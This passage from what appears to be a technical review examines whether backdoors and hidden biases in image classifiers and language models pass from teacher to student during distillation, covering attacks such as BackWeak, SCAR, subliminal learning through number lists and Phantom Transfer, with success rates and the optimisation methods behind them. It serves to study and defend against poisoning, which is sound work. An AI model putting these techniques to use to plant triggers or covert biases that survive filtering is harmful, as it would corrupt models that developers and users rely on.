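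On 50 classes of ImageNet, by contrast, the trigger worked on only about 1% of images in clean models but on 54% to 62% in students of the backdoored teacher. This looks like a real backdoor, but the teacher's accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 27%, too low for anyone to choose to distil it. Wang and Zhao had limited the trigger's strength to make the comparison fair, so the original attack may reduce accuracy less.

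ATBA could have the same weakness. A word found only in positive reviews may well push a clean classifier towards "positive". Cheng and colleagues describe their triggers as having "enough adversarial characteristics".

### Planting the backdoor gently

Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak, does not need a stand-in student. The attacker starts with a clean teacher, finds a faint pattern that hardly affects it, and fine-tunes the teacher in very small steps to associate the pattern with the target class.

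The size of the steps determines whether the backdoor survives. Wang and Zhao planted the same backdoor with larger and smaller steps, and the trigger worked on the teacher at least 99% of the time in every case. In the student, it worked on 3.6% of images with the largest steps and 97.4% with steps a hundred times smaller. A developer or attacker who measured only the teacher could not have told these cases apart.

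Wang and Zhao propose that with large steps, the teacher learns the trigger as a separate rule that doesn't affect its answers on clean images. With small steps, they suggest, the teacher builds the trigger into features it also uses for clean images, which slightly shifts its probabilities on those images. The first teacher is like one that ignores $x_2$ below 0.5, and the second is like one that responds in proportion to it. The measured results fit this explanation well, although Wang and Zhao did not measure the shifts.

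Adding the trigger to images raised the share that clean models put in the target class by less than 6 percentage points, so students that respond to it have acquired a backdoor. In logit distillation, the trigger succeeded on 93% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 70% to 81% of ImageNet images, depending on the student's architecture. The attacker and the victim used separate halves of each dataset. Even when the trigger was a plain white square, which had almost no effect on clean models, the backdoor passed to a CIFAR-10 student with a 75% success rate.

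The developer's choices matter too. The students in these experiments also trained on correct labels, and the backdoor had to compete with them.

| Weight on the teacher (temperature 5) | Student success | Temperature (weight 0.5) | Student success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1 | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 86.1% | 3 | 96.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 5 | 97.4% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 9 | 97.1% |

Raising the temperature helps the backdoor survive because it magnifies the small probabilities that make up the backdoor's signal on clean images. A developer with an unlabelled transfer set is at greater risk than anyone in this table, because there are no correct labels to dilute the teacher's influence.

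### A backdoor that only the student shows

In all of these attacks, someone who found the trigger could confirm the backdoor by trying it on the teacher. This test fails against SCAR, the attack presented in *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The SCAR teacher classifies triggered images correctly, but students distilled from it on clean images misclassify triggered ones.

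The toy teacher can do this with one extra term:

$$h(x)=x_1+5x_2-5\,m(x_2), \qquad m(x_2)=\begin{cases}x_2 & \text{if } x_2>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the full trigger, the last two terms cancel and the teacher answers correctly. On clean inputs $x_2$ is never above 0.1, so the correction stays at zero, and the student learns the weight of 5 from the teacher's scores without learning the correction.

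SCAR has to find weights with this property in a large network. It does so by solving one optimisation problem inside another. Let $\varphi$ stand for the teacher's weights and $\theta$ for those of a simulated student. The inner problem is ordinary distillation on clean images:

$$\theta(\varphi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(x),y\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_\varphi(x)\,\|\,g_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

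The outer problem adjusts the teacher, taking into account what the student will learn from it. With $t$ as the target label and equal weight on every term, it is

$$\min_{\varphi}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(h_\varphi(x),y\big)+\ell\big(h_\varphi(x^{*}),y\big)+\ell\big(g_{\theta(\varphi)}(x),y\big)+\ell\big(g_{\theta(\varphi)}(x^{*}),t\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms keep the teacher correct with and without the trigger. The third keeps the student correct on clean images, and the fourth makes it give the attacker's label on triggered ones.

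The difficulty lies in the last two terms, because the attacker can change the student only by changing the teacher. To improve $\varphi$, the attacker has to know how the fully trained student would respond to a small change in its teacher. If $L$ is the inner loss, its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero once the student has finished learning, and it has to stay zero as the teacher changes. This gives

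$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\varphi}$$

The matrix to invert has a row and a column for every weight in the student, so Chen and colleagues approximate the result step by step. They also train the simulated student only briefly in each round. The whole process took about 21 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10.

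On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on the teacher 1.5% of the time, but after logit distillation it worked on three kinds of student 86% to 99.9% of the time. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the rates were 2.1% for the teacher and 54% to 82% for the students. The attack also survived two other kinds of distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features or the relations between its outputs. The success rate fell to between 55% and 76% when the transfer set came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but different pictures, although the teacher was also much less accurate on those pictures.

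It is less clear that SCAR plants a backdoor. Before this training, the attacker searches for a pattern that already fools both a clean teacher and its clean student. When a simple white patch replaced that pattern, the attack's success rate on the student was about 1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern resembles a universal adversarial perturbation. Their results list a 0% success rate for clean models, but that figure can hardly be for this pattern, which was chosen because it fools clean models.

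Wang and Zhao suspect that SCAR mostly trains the teacher to resist a pattern that fools other models, and that distillation fails to pass this resistance on to the student. They tested a simplified version of SCAR that leaves out the simulated student and only trains the teacher to ignore the pattern. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 as they made the pattern stronger.

| Largest change to a pixel (of 255 levels) | Extra images a clean teacher puts in the target class | Success on the resistant teacher | Success on its student |
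|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 points | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 70 points | 1.4% | 32.5% |
| 24 | 88 points | 1.5% | 61.2% |
| 32 | 90 points | 1.5% | 87.1% |

With ten equally common classes, the largest possible increase is 90 points. The student was somewhat less vulnerable than a clean teacher at every strength, so it may even have inherited a little of the resistance. But the two networks have different architectures, so this comparison is only approximate.

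The simplified version differs from SCAR. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, leaving out the simulated student cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 82.9% on one architecture and from 86.3% to 31.4% on another. The two-level optimisation therefore seems to help, at least for students that differ a lot from the teacher. To measure how much of SCAR's success comes from a backdoor, someone would have to test its exact trigger on students of a clean teacher and subtract that success rate.

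The right fix for the attack depends on whether the student has a real backdoor or the pattern also fools clean models. Testing the teacher is not enough in either case. If the student has a real backdoor, distilling from a trusted teacher removes it. If the pattern also fools clean models, changing teachers won't help, and the developer needs a student that resists adversarial examples in general.

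### Probabilities or text

De Muri and colleagues distilled from probabilities throughout, so Mansurov and colleagues are mistaken when they describe those earlier failures as failures of sequence distillation. Their own experiments, however, compare sequence distillation with distillation from probabilities on the same data.

Their backdoor makes a model refuse harmless requests. They planted it in a Qwen3 and a Gemma model, both of which then refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. They distilled each into two students, one the same size and one smaller, using 3,000 ordinary questions from the open Dolly collection. Of the four triggers, one consisted of words common in the transfer set, in the style of T-MTB, and the others were a rare word and two arbitrary numbers. The table shows how often the students refused triggered requests.

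| Student | Probabilities, common words | Probabilities, rare triggers | Text, common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B (same size) | 85.5% | 41.5% to 46.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2B (smaller) | 56.5% | 17.0% to 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (same size) | 69.0% | 10.5% to 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (smaller) | 19.0% | 6.5% to 11.0% | 0.0% |

With the common-word trigger and logit distillation, students refused only 4% to 6% of plain requests, so the high figures do not come from a general tendency to refuse. With sequence distillation, students behaved like models that had not been distilled from the teacher.

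The transfer of the rare triggers is surprising, since De Muri and colleagues' baseline suggests they should not transfer. One possible reason is that these teachers had much stronger backdoors than most of the six in that baseline. Another is that the students learned to refuse after any odd insertion, as Sumit and colleagues' models did. Ordinary questions contain many unusual names and numbers, which might slightly activate a backdoor that isn't specific to its trigger. Mansurov and colleagues did not test other strings, so their results cannot show how specific the students' backdoors are.

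The students also never produced the exact refusal sentence that the teachers had learned. Their refusals were worded differently, so scoring by exact match would have put every success rate in the table at 0%. A language model judged the refusals, and its judgments matched human ones on 98% of a sample of 50. Most of the results come from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 85.5% and 1.5% is far too large to be noise.

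Text does carry other knowledge from teacher to student. In the same study, Qwen3-0.6B learned from the written answers of a teacher trained on school science questions, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of such questions, rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. After the same distillation from a clean teacher, it scored 49.2%. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this kind of knowledge changes a teacher's answers broadly, while a backdoor hardly changes them unless the trigger is present.

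The toy model points to the same explanation, since a label hides any shift too small to change it. But sampled text hides less than a label does. Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $s$ the student's. At temperature 1, logit distillation pushes the student's raw scores by an amount proportional to $p-s$. Sequence distillation replaces $p$ with $e_y$, which is 1 for the token $y$ that the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. If the teacher samples $y$ from $p$, then

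$$\mathbb{E}[\,e_y-s\,]=p-s$$

On average, logit distillation and sequence distillation push the student in the same direction, and sequence distillation just adds a lot of noise. Suppose a common trigger word raises the teacher's chance of starting a refusal from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that 1,000 of the 3,000 questions contain such a word. With logit distillation, the student's training targets include the increase for all 1,000 questions. With sequence distillation, the training text contains about one extra refusal, which a developer might well filter out.

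A transfer set of a million questions with the same proportions would contain about 300 extra refusals. Text may therefore protect the student less as the transfer set grows, and an experiment with 3,000 questions is too small to rule this out. Always taking the teacher's most likely token would remove the small probabilities altogether, as the labels do in the toy model.

### What the attacker has to know

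The attacks differ more in their assumptions than in their success rates. All the figures in the last column are for logit distillation.

| Attack | Knowledge of the transfer set | Knowledge of the student | Success on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, as re-implemented by Wang and Zhao | The data itself | None, but simulates one | 92% to 96% on CIFAR-10, no better than on clean models |
| ATBA | The same dataset | The same type of architecture | Over 80% |
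| T-MTB, prepared for Alpaca | Which public datasets are likely | A vocabulary that matches the teacher's | 8% to 24% for harmful requests, 11% to 63% for French |
| BackWeak | Images from a similar source | None | 93% to 99% on CIFAR-10, 70% to 81% on ImageNet |
| SCAR | Images from the same source in the main tests | None, but simulates one | 86% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, part of it probably due to the pattern alone |
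| Mansurov and colleagues' common-word trigger | Which words are common in it | The same model family | 19% to 86% |

An attacker doesn't need to know much about the student's architecture, at least for images. Knowing the distillation data matters more for text than for images, perhaps because two sets of photographs of the same ten classes are more alike than a set of conversations and a set of mathematics problems.

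In every attack in the table, the student learns from more than the teacher's final answers, so published models are the main concern. On current evidence, a developer who collects only text from a hosted model is much better protected against these attacks. Someone with a downloaded teacher could also distil from text alone, and may not lose much by it. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers had trained on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and students distilled on Dolly gained an average of 4.8 points on it with either method.

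## Can a backdoor pass through data unrelated to it?

Most backdoors that survive distillation on text do so because something in the transfer set resembles the trigger. But even a transfer set of plain number lists can be unsafe when the teacher and the student share a base model, meaning that both began as copies of the same trained network.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the underlying effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The teacher had a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it to love owls. It then generated lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student trained on these numbers, without the system prompt, also came to prefer owls. The effect appears mainly when teacher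 and student share a base model.

A love of owls is present whatever the input, though. For a backdoor to pass, the student has to learn both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it from data that contains neither.

### A backdoor passed on through numbers

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested this with a backdoor triggered by female names. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 2,500 questions to answer in French if the question contained a female name and in English otherwise. The examples included as many male names as female ones, so the model had to learn to respond to female names rather than to names in general. Three teachers trained this way answered in French an average of 95.5% of the time when the question contained a female name, and never otherwise.

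Each teacher then continued lists of numbers. The researchers kept about 90,000 of the continuations, favouring those most typical of the teacher, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B to match the teacher's probabilities. They included only the probabilities of tokens that can occur in a list of numbers, which excluded French words, even those with a tiny probability.

The table shows how often the students answered in French. The last column is for a student that trained on sampled numbers, without the probabilities.

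| Question contains | Probabilities, average of three students | Probabilities, range | Sampled numbers, one student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A female name the teacher had trained on | 23.5% | 15.0% to 38.8% | 8.5% |
| A new female name | 20.2% | 11.8% to 36.8% | 8.2% |
| A female name in a new question format | 17.3% | 10.2% to 28.2% | 7.8% |
| A male name or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row is the most impressive because male names are a demanding test for false triggers, and the students never confused them with female names. The students had learned a fairly general rule, since it also worked for names the teacher had not seen in training.

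The spread between students looks large partly because of how the researchers measured success. They also recorded how far a female name shifted each model's log-probabilities from English towards French, and by that measure each student's shift was between 25% and 32% of its own teacher's. The models always wrote their most likely answer, so a student answered a question in French only when the shift was large enough to make French more likely than English. A success rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that nothing has passed to the student.

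The backdoor passed much less efficiently through sampled numbers. The student trained on them needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as the others, and gave its first French answer only after about 3.4 million. It had reached 17.0% shortly before the end of training, so the final 8.5% may understate the effect. This was a single run with a different kind of teacher, so the factor of 50 is only a rough guide to how much more data a student needs without the probabilities.

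The result is also fragile. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They placed these only in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. When they placed them throughout the network, at the same size, students never answered more than 1.0% of questions in French. The researchers acknowledge that restricting LoRA to attention layers is not standard practice. A developer would also have no reason to select the lists most typical of the teacher, although an attacker who supplied the lists could do so.

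### How a shared weight gives the backdoor away

A toy model with a single adjustable weight $u$ shows how numbers can carry a backdoor. As before, $x_1$ (+1 or −1) is the evidence and $x_2$ the strength of the trigger:

$$g_u(x) = (1+0.1u)\,x_1 + 5u\,x_2$$

The base model has $u=0$ and does not respond to the trigger. The attacker fine-tunes it to $u=1$, which gives the teacher $h(x)=1.1x_1+5x_2$. Because the model has only one weight, adding the response to the trigger also slightly strengthens the response to the evidence.

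Now the developer distils the teacher into another copy of the base model, using only inputs with $x_2=0$. With squared error as the loss, and since $x_1^2=1$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\big(g_u(x)-h(x)\big)^2 = 0.02\,(u-1)$$

The gradient is zero only at $u=1$, so the student keeps moving until it has copied the teacher's weight exactly. If each step subtracts the gradient, $u = 1-0.98^n$ after $n$ steps. After 12 steps, the full trigger already overrides contrary evidence.

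A student with separate weights, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, starts from the same function with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. It learns 1.1 and 0.

| Model | Score without the trigger ($x_1=+1$, $x_2=0$) | Score with the trigger ($x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$) | Answer with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −1.0 | no |
| Teacher | 1.1 | 3.9 | yes |
| Student with the shared weight | 1.1 | 3.9 | yes |
| Student with separate weights | 1.1 | −1.1 | no |

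The two students behave identically on every clean input, but only one has the backdoor. The difference comes from how their weights connect clean and triggered inputs, which the transfer set cannot show.

The same model suggests why sampled answers need so much more data. On an input with $x_1=+1$, the base model says "yes" with probability 73.1% and the teacher with probability 75.0%. A student trained on the teacher's score can learn this difference from one example, while a student trained only on sampled answers needs roughly 2,000 to distinguish it from chance variation.

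The leak depends entirely on the term $0.1u$. If the attacker could add the response to the trigger without changing anything else, the teacher and the base model would agree on all clean inputs, and sharing a base would not help the backdoor spread. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues does this, but ordinary fine-tuning rarely does, because it adjusts weights the network also uses for other things.

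### What imitation guarantees, and what it doesn't

Real networks have billions of weights, so a student could match the teacher's numbers in many ways. Still, a weaker version of the toy result holds for any network. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the change that the attacker's fine-tuning made to them. $J(x)$ again contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, taken at $\theta_0$. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about $J(x)\Delta$. The student takes one small gradient step, of size $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference over the transfer set $U$. It moves by

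$$\delta = \eta \sum_{x\in U} J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta$$

Taking the inner product with the teacher's own change gives

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\sum_{x\in U}\big\|J(x)\Delta\big\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the inputs are about. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on any output in the transfer set. If the student has a different base model, the argument doesn't apply, because the student's derivatives differ and its weights don't correspond to the teacher's.

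Suppose the teacher's change came from one small gradient step on some loss $L$. Then $\Delta$ points directly down the slope of $L$, and the inequality means the student's step lowers $L$ too, or at least doesn't raise it. This is roughly the theorem Cloud and colleagues proved. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, because it covers only the student's first update.

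It also doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will transfer. The teacher's loss averages over all of its training examples, including the ordinary ones, and the student can lower this average without learning the trigger. A model with two shared weights makes the problem clear:

$$g(x) = (1+0.3u-0.1v)\,x_1 + (u+4v)\,x_2$$

The base model again has $u=v=0$. The teacher has $u=v=1$, so it computes $1.2x_1+5x_2$. When the student trains on inputs with $x_2=0$, every gradient step moves it along the direction (0.3, −0.1), and it stops at $u=0.6$ and $v=-0.2$. It now matches the teacher on every clean input, and the inner product of the two weight changes is 0.4, which is positive, as guaranteed. But its response to the trigger is $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, where the teacher's is 5, so it has moved slightly away from the backdoor even though its weights have moved towards the teacher's overall.

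In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured whether the alignment lasts through a whole training run, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learned digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of test digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

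At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for imitating the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits. The two were aligned on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed this alignment from each update, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, though it imitated the three outputs just as well as before. So a very weak alignment can have a large effect if it persists. However, digit recognition is a broad skill that made up most of what the teacher had learned, whereas a response to a rare trigger is a much smaller part of a language model's fine-tuning.

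### Competing explanations

The first-order argument applies to any network but doesn't explain why language models pass on some traits and not others. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations.

Blank and colleagues think that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They found that a system prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, the four that a steering vector could never make Qwen2.5 prefer also failed to pass to students.

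A fixed vector can carry a backdoor even though the model adds it whether or not the trigger is present, because later layers can combine it with what the input contains. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to create the teacher for their experiment with sampled numbers, and that teacher's student still distinguished female names from male ones.

Other results suggest that the steering vector accounts for only part of what a student learns. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no model could have seen before. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, and the best steering vector they could find explained 39%. On inputs halfway between the training values, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*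 (2026) reports that students of steered teachers learn to imitate a steering vector, whereas students of prompted teachers do not. This finding contradicts Blank and colleagues fairly directly.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a second explanation, that transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removes the effect. This is compatible with the steering-vector explanation, since it identifies the informative tokens but not what the student learns from them. It also fits the finding that sampled text needs so much data, if only a few tokens in each list carry any information.

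The third account treats a language model as approximately linear. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on a talk by Abhishek Shetty, set it out as follows. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a user's prompt and $r$ a response. The assumption is that

$$\log \Pr[r\mid p,s] \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

where $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ are lists of perhaps 10,000 numbers. Training on responses without a system prompt then mostly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default position. When a teacher with system prompt $s$ generates the responses, each one is on average more likely with the prompt than without it:

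$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log \Pr[r\mid p,s]-\log \Pr[r\mid p]\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Pr[\cdot\mid p,s]\,\|\,\Pr[\cdot\mid p]\big) \ge 0$$

On average, each list of numbers therefore pushes the student slightly from $\phi(\varnothing)$ towards $\phi(s)$, and thousands of these pushes add up. The prompt $s$ need not describe a simple preference. It could be "answer in French if you see a female name", though such an instruction may hardly affect how a model continues a list of numbers, and the push would then be tiny.

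Syla and Li further assume that $\psi$ is similar in different models, so the effect should spread between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports such spread for pairs of better and worse responses selected using this theory. The effect mostly doesn't spread through numbers, perhaps because different models' predictions are much more similar for ordinary language than for random numbers. Similarly, Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from one model, OLMo, made lists of numbers from another, Qwen, harder to predict instead of easier.

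### Weak and negative results

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is too unstable to be a dependable channel. In their experiments, it peaked when LoRA added a moderate number of weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Later experiments with better-tuned learning rates and up to a million lists of numbers produced the effect with full training as well, so "artifact" now looks too strong. But training more weights does seem to require more data, which fits what Dubiński and colleagues saw with their backdoor.

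Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only under the system prompt from the student's training. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under a different one. This is close to an accidental backdoor with the system prompt as its trigger, and an evaluator who used a different prompt would have missed it.

The refusal backdoors that Mansurov and colleagues tested did not pass through sampled numbers. Students trained on the numbers refused 2.1% of triggered requests on average, and the untrained base models refused 2.2%. With the teacher's probabilities, the students' average rose to 9.9%. But the test with sampled numbers used only 3,000 lists, and the researchers trained all of the students' weights. Dubiński and colleagues needed over a thousand times as many lists to get French answers from sampled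 numbers, so the two results don't conflict.

In an informal experiment that two researchers posted on a forum, student models picked up a backdoored teacher's behaviour without the trigger condition. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model to talk about owls whenever a request began with a certain word. They then collected its answers to ordinary requests that lacked the word, removed any answers that mentioned owls or related words, and trained new copies of Llama on the rest. These students named owls as their favourite animal more often than students of a clean teacher did, but the trigger made no useful difference and may have weakened the preference.

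The teacher's backdoor may have been imprecise, since some of the answers that the filter removed were openly about owls even though the trigger was absent. Training on such a teacher's answers encourages a mild general preference for owls but gives the student little information about when to suppress it. By contrast, the teachers with the French backdoor had trained on male names as counterexamples and never answered them in French. The forum experiment was small, so this is only a possible explanation, but it suggests that a student is more likely to learn a precise backdoor if its teacher has one.

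Broad changes pass more easily than conditional ones. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues used steering vectors to shift how two teachers responded to harmful requests, then distilled students on harmless data only. They report a transfer ratio of up to 0.61 for Qwen2.5. For Llama-2, the ratio reached 0.25 to 0.32 only after the steering passed a certain strength.

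None of these results shows an effect between unrelated base models. Dubiński and colleagues tested for one with letter counting, but not with the backdoor. They trained a Qwen student on answers that a teacher good at counting letters gave to unrelated instructions, and the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.8% before the same kind of training and 9.5% after it.

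### Phantom Transfer

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) does cross between model families. It adapts subliminal learning, replacing the numbers with short answers to ordinary instructions. The teacher model had a hidden bias in favor of a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed answers that referred to the target or visibly favored it. The remaining data looked like it was meant to teach a model to be brief.

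Students trained on these answers still favoured the target. Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, a Llama 3.1 student answered "Reagan" 74% of the time and a Qwen3 student 96%. Students whose teacher lacked the bias never did. The attack also worked on GPT-4.1, but its strength was hard to predict. When the target was Catholicism, the same Qwen3 model named it only 12% of the time, and a Gemma 4 student answered "Reagan" only 6% of the time.

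All of this passed through text, without the teacher's probabilities. Distilling from text alone therefore protects much better against a conditional backdoor than against a broad change of attitude.

This attack depends on the share of poisoned examples, whereas the triggered attacks of Souly and colleagues depend on their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The type of request also mattered. The student named the target more than half the time when trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, but less than 20% of the time when trained on answers to somewhat narrower ones.

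An early objection was that the filters had missed some obvious examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* mentions that the Stalin-loving teacher's answers were full of phrases about "forging ahead". Draganov and colleagues therefore tried much stronger filters. They told another language model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, and asked it to remove anything suspicious, but it removed at most 5.8% of the examples. They also had a model paraphrase every answer. The table averages their results over the four targets and two students, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version.

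| Treatment of the poisoned data | How often students named the target |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the examples | 58% |
| Removal by a model that knew the attack and the target | 51% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal. That is fair for the filter, but paraphrasing removed more than a third of the effect on average, and over two thirds for Reagan in the smaller model. Some of the signal presumably lies in the exact wording and the rest in what the answers mention. Nobody has yet identified the signal. Steering vectors don't seem to explain the effect, because data from steered teachers mostly had a weaker effect, even when it expressed the target sentiment openly.

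The researchers then tried to make the attitude conditional, so that a student would favour Catholicism only when a request mentioned Reagan. This partly worked. All four students named Catholicism more often after a mention of Reagan than after an unrelated topic, and neither the informed filter nor paraphrasing stopped the effect. But mentioning the United States also had some effect, so the trigger was not very specific. Training students to favour Reagan when a request mentioned Catholicism worked much less well.

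### Is this distillation or data poisoning?

Draganov and colleagues describe Phantom Transfer as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a dataset that a company uses for fine-tuning. The version without a trigger fits an attack through a teacher just as well, because its questions come from Alpaca and the attacker supplies only the answers. A company that ran the same biased teacher on Alpaca itself would get much the same data.

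The version with a trigger is data poisoning in the stricter sense, because the attacker also rewrites half of the questions. The student learns the condition from how the attacker pairs questions with answers, since the teacher has no backdoor. The attacker cannot do this if the victim writes all the questions.

| | French backdoor through numbers | Phantom Transfer without a trigger | Phantom Transfer with a trigger |
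|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has to control | The teacher | The teacher or its answers | The answers and some of the questions |
| Teacher has a backdoor | Yes | No | No |
| Works between model families | Not tested; related traits did not transfer | Yes | Yes |
| What the student acquires | A precise but weak backdoor | A general attitude | An attitude with a loose trigger |

No backdoored teacher in these experiments passed its backdoor to a student from another model family through unrelated data. The first column therefore mainly concerns developers who distil a fine-tuned open model into a fresh copy of its base model. They could avoid the shared weights by choosing a different base for the student, but Phantom Transfer would still work.

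## What changes when the inputs given to the teacher are not clean?

With clean inputs, the attacker depends on the transfer set happening to contain something like the trigger. De Muri and colleagues found that rare triggers mostly fail under these conditions. The attack is much easier if a few inputs contain the trigger itself, because the teacher then produces the target behaviour during distillation. Poisoned inputs can even give a student a backdoor when the teacher has none.

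### A few prompts with the trigger

Trigger exposure is the share of the transfer set that contains the trigger. Fu and colleagues measured how much exposure a backdoor needs to transfer from teacher to student in on-policy distillation, where the student writes every response and the teacher only supplies probabilities. Their main backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests when an uncommon word appears in a background sentence. The backdoored teachers complied with at least 85% of requests that contained the trigger and at most 10% of those that didn't.

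The transfer sets had about 10,000 prompts and no answers. With 0.5% exposure, or about 50 prompts, the attack's success rate on the students ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four Llama and Qwen pairs. With 2% exposure, it reached 89.2%. Other target behaviours also passed to the students. At 2% exposure, students mislabelled the sentiment of more than 90% of positive texts with the trigger, and a backdoor that makes a model talk like a pirate worked 69% to 77% of the time.

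Fu and colleagues also compared on-policy distillation with three older methods, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student and 2% exposure.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Success rate | False trigger rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Logit distillation | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
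| Logit distillation with the on-policy loss | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |

They conclude that backdoors pass much more easily through on-policy distillation. This is probably right for this pair of models, but the evidence is weak. The averages and spreads suggest three runs with 20 to 40 test requests each, and the on-policy students also complied more often without the trigger than students trained with two of the older methods. The third row suggests that the choice of loss does not explain the gap, so the remaining explanation is that the student trains on its own text.

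The last row may matter more to developers. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, the earlier study of refusal backdoors, students trained on text the teacher generated from clean inputs refused at most 3% of requests containing a trigger made of common words. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the training text included about 190 answers to triggered prompts, and the backdoor worked more than half the time. Collecting only text from a teacher therefore gives much less protection when the prompts contain the trigger.

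How the backdoor passes is less obvious in on-policy distillation, since nobody ever shows the student a harmful answer. Fu and colleagues tested whether the student learns it by occasionally writing a harmful answer by chance, which the teacher then rates highly. They deleted every student response with harmful content before the teacher could score it, and the success rate still rose with exposure in much the same way.

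The student can learn the backdoor from its own refusals because the teacher scores each token. If the student starts to refuse a triggered request, the backdoored teacher gives those words a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to use them again. Filtering harmful text out of the training run will therefore not stop the backdoor. However, the filter may have missed responses that only began to comply, so some of the learning could have come from those.

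### Removing the teacher's signal

Another experiment changed the teacher's probabilities directly. Fu and colleagues paired each triggered prompt with a clean twin, which had a more common word in place of the trigger and meant the same thing. Let $\ell_T$ and $\ell_C$ be the teacher's log-probabilities for the next token after the triggered and the clean prompt. The researchers averaged the two,

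$$M = \frac{\ell_T+\ell_C}{2}$$

then turned $M$ back into probabilities and used these as the target for both prompts.

Suppose the teacher starts a compliant answer with probability 80% when the trigger is present and 2% when it is absent, and otherwise refuses. After averaging, the target is 22% in both cases. The student may become somewhat more likely to comply, but the targets don't train it to treat the two prompts differently. In the experiment, the success rate fell sharply and the difference between triggered and clean prompts almost disappeared.

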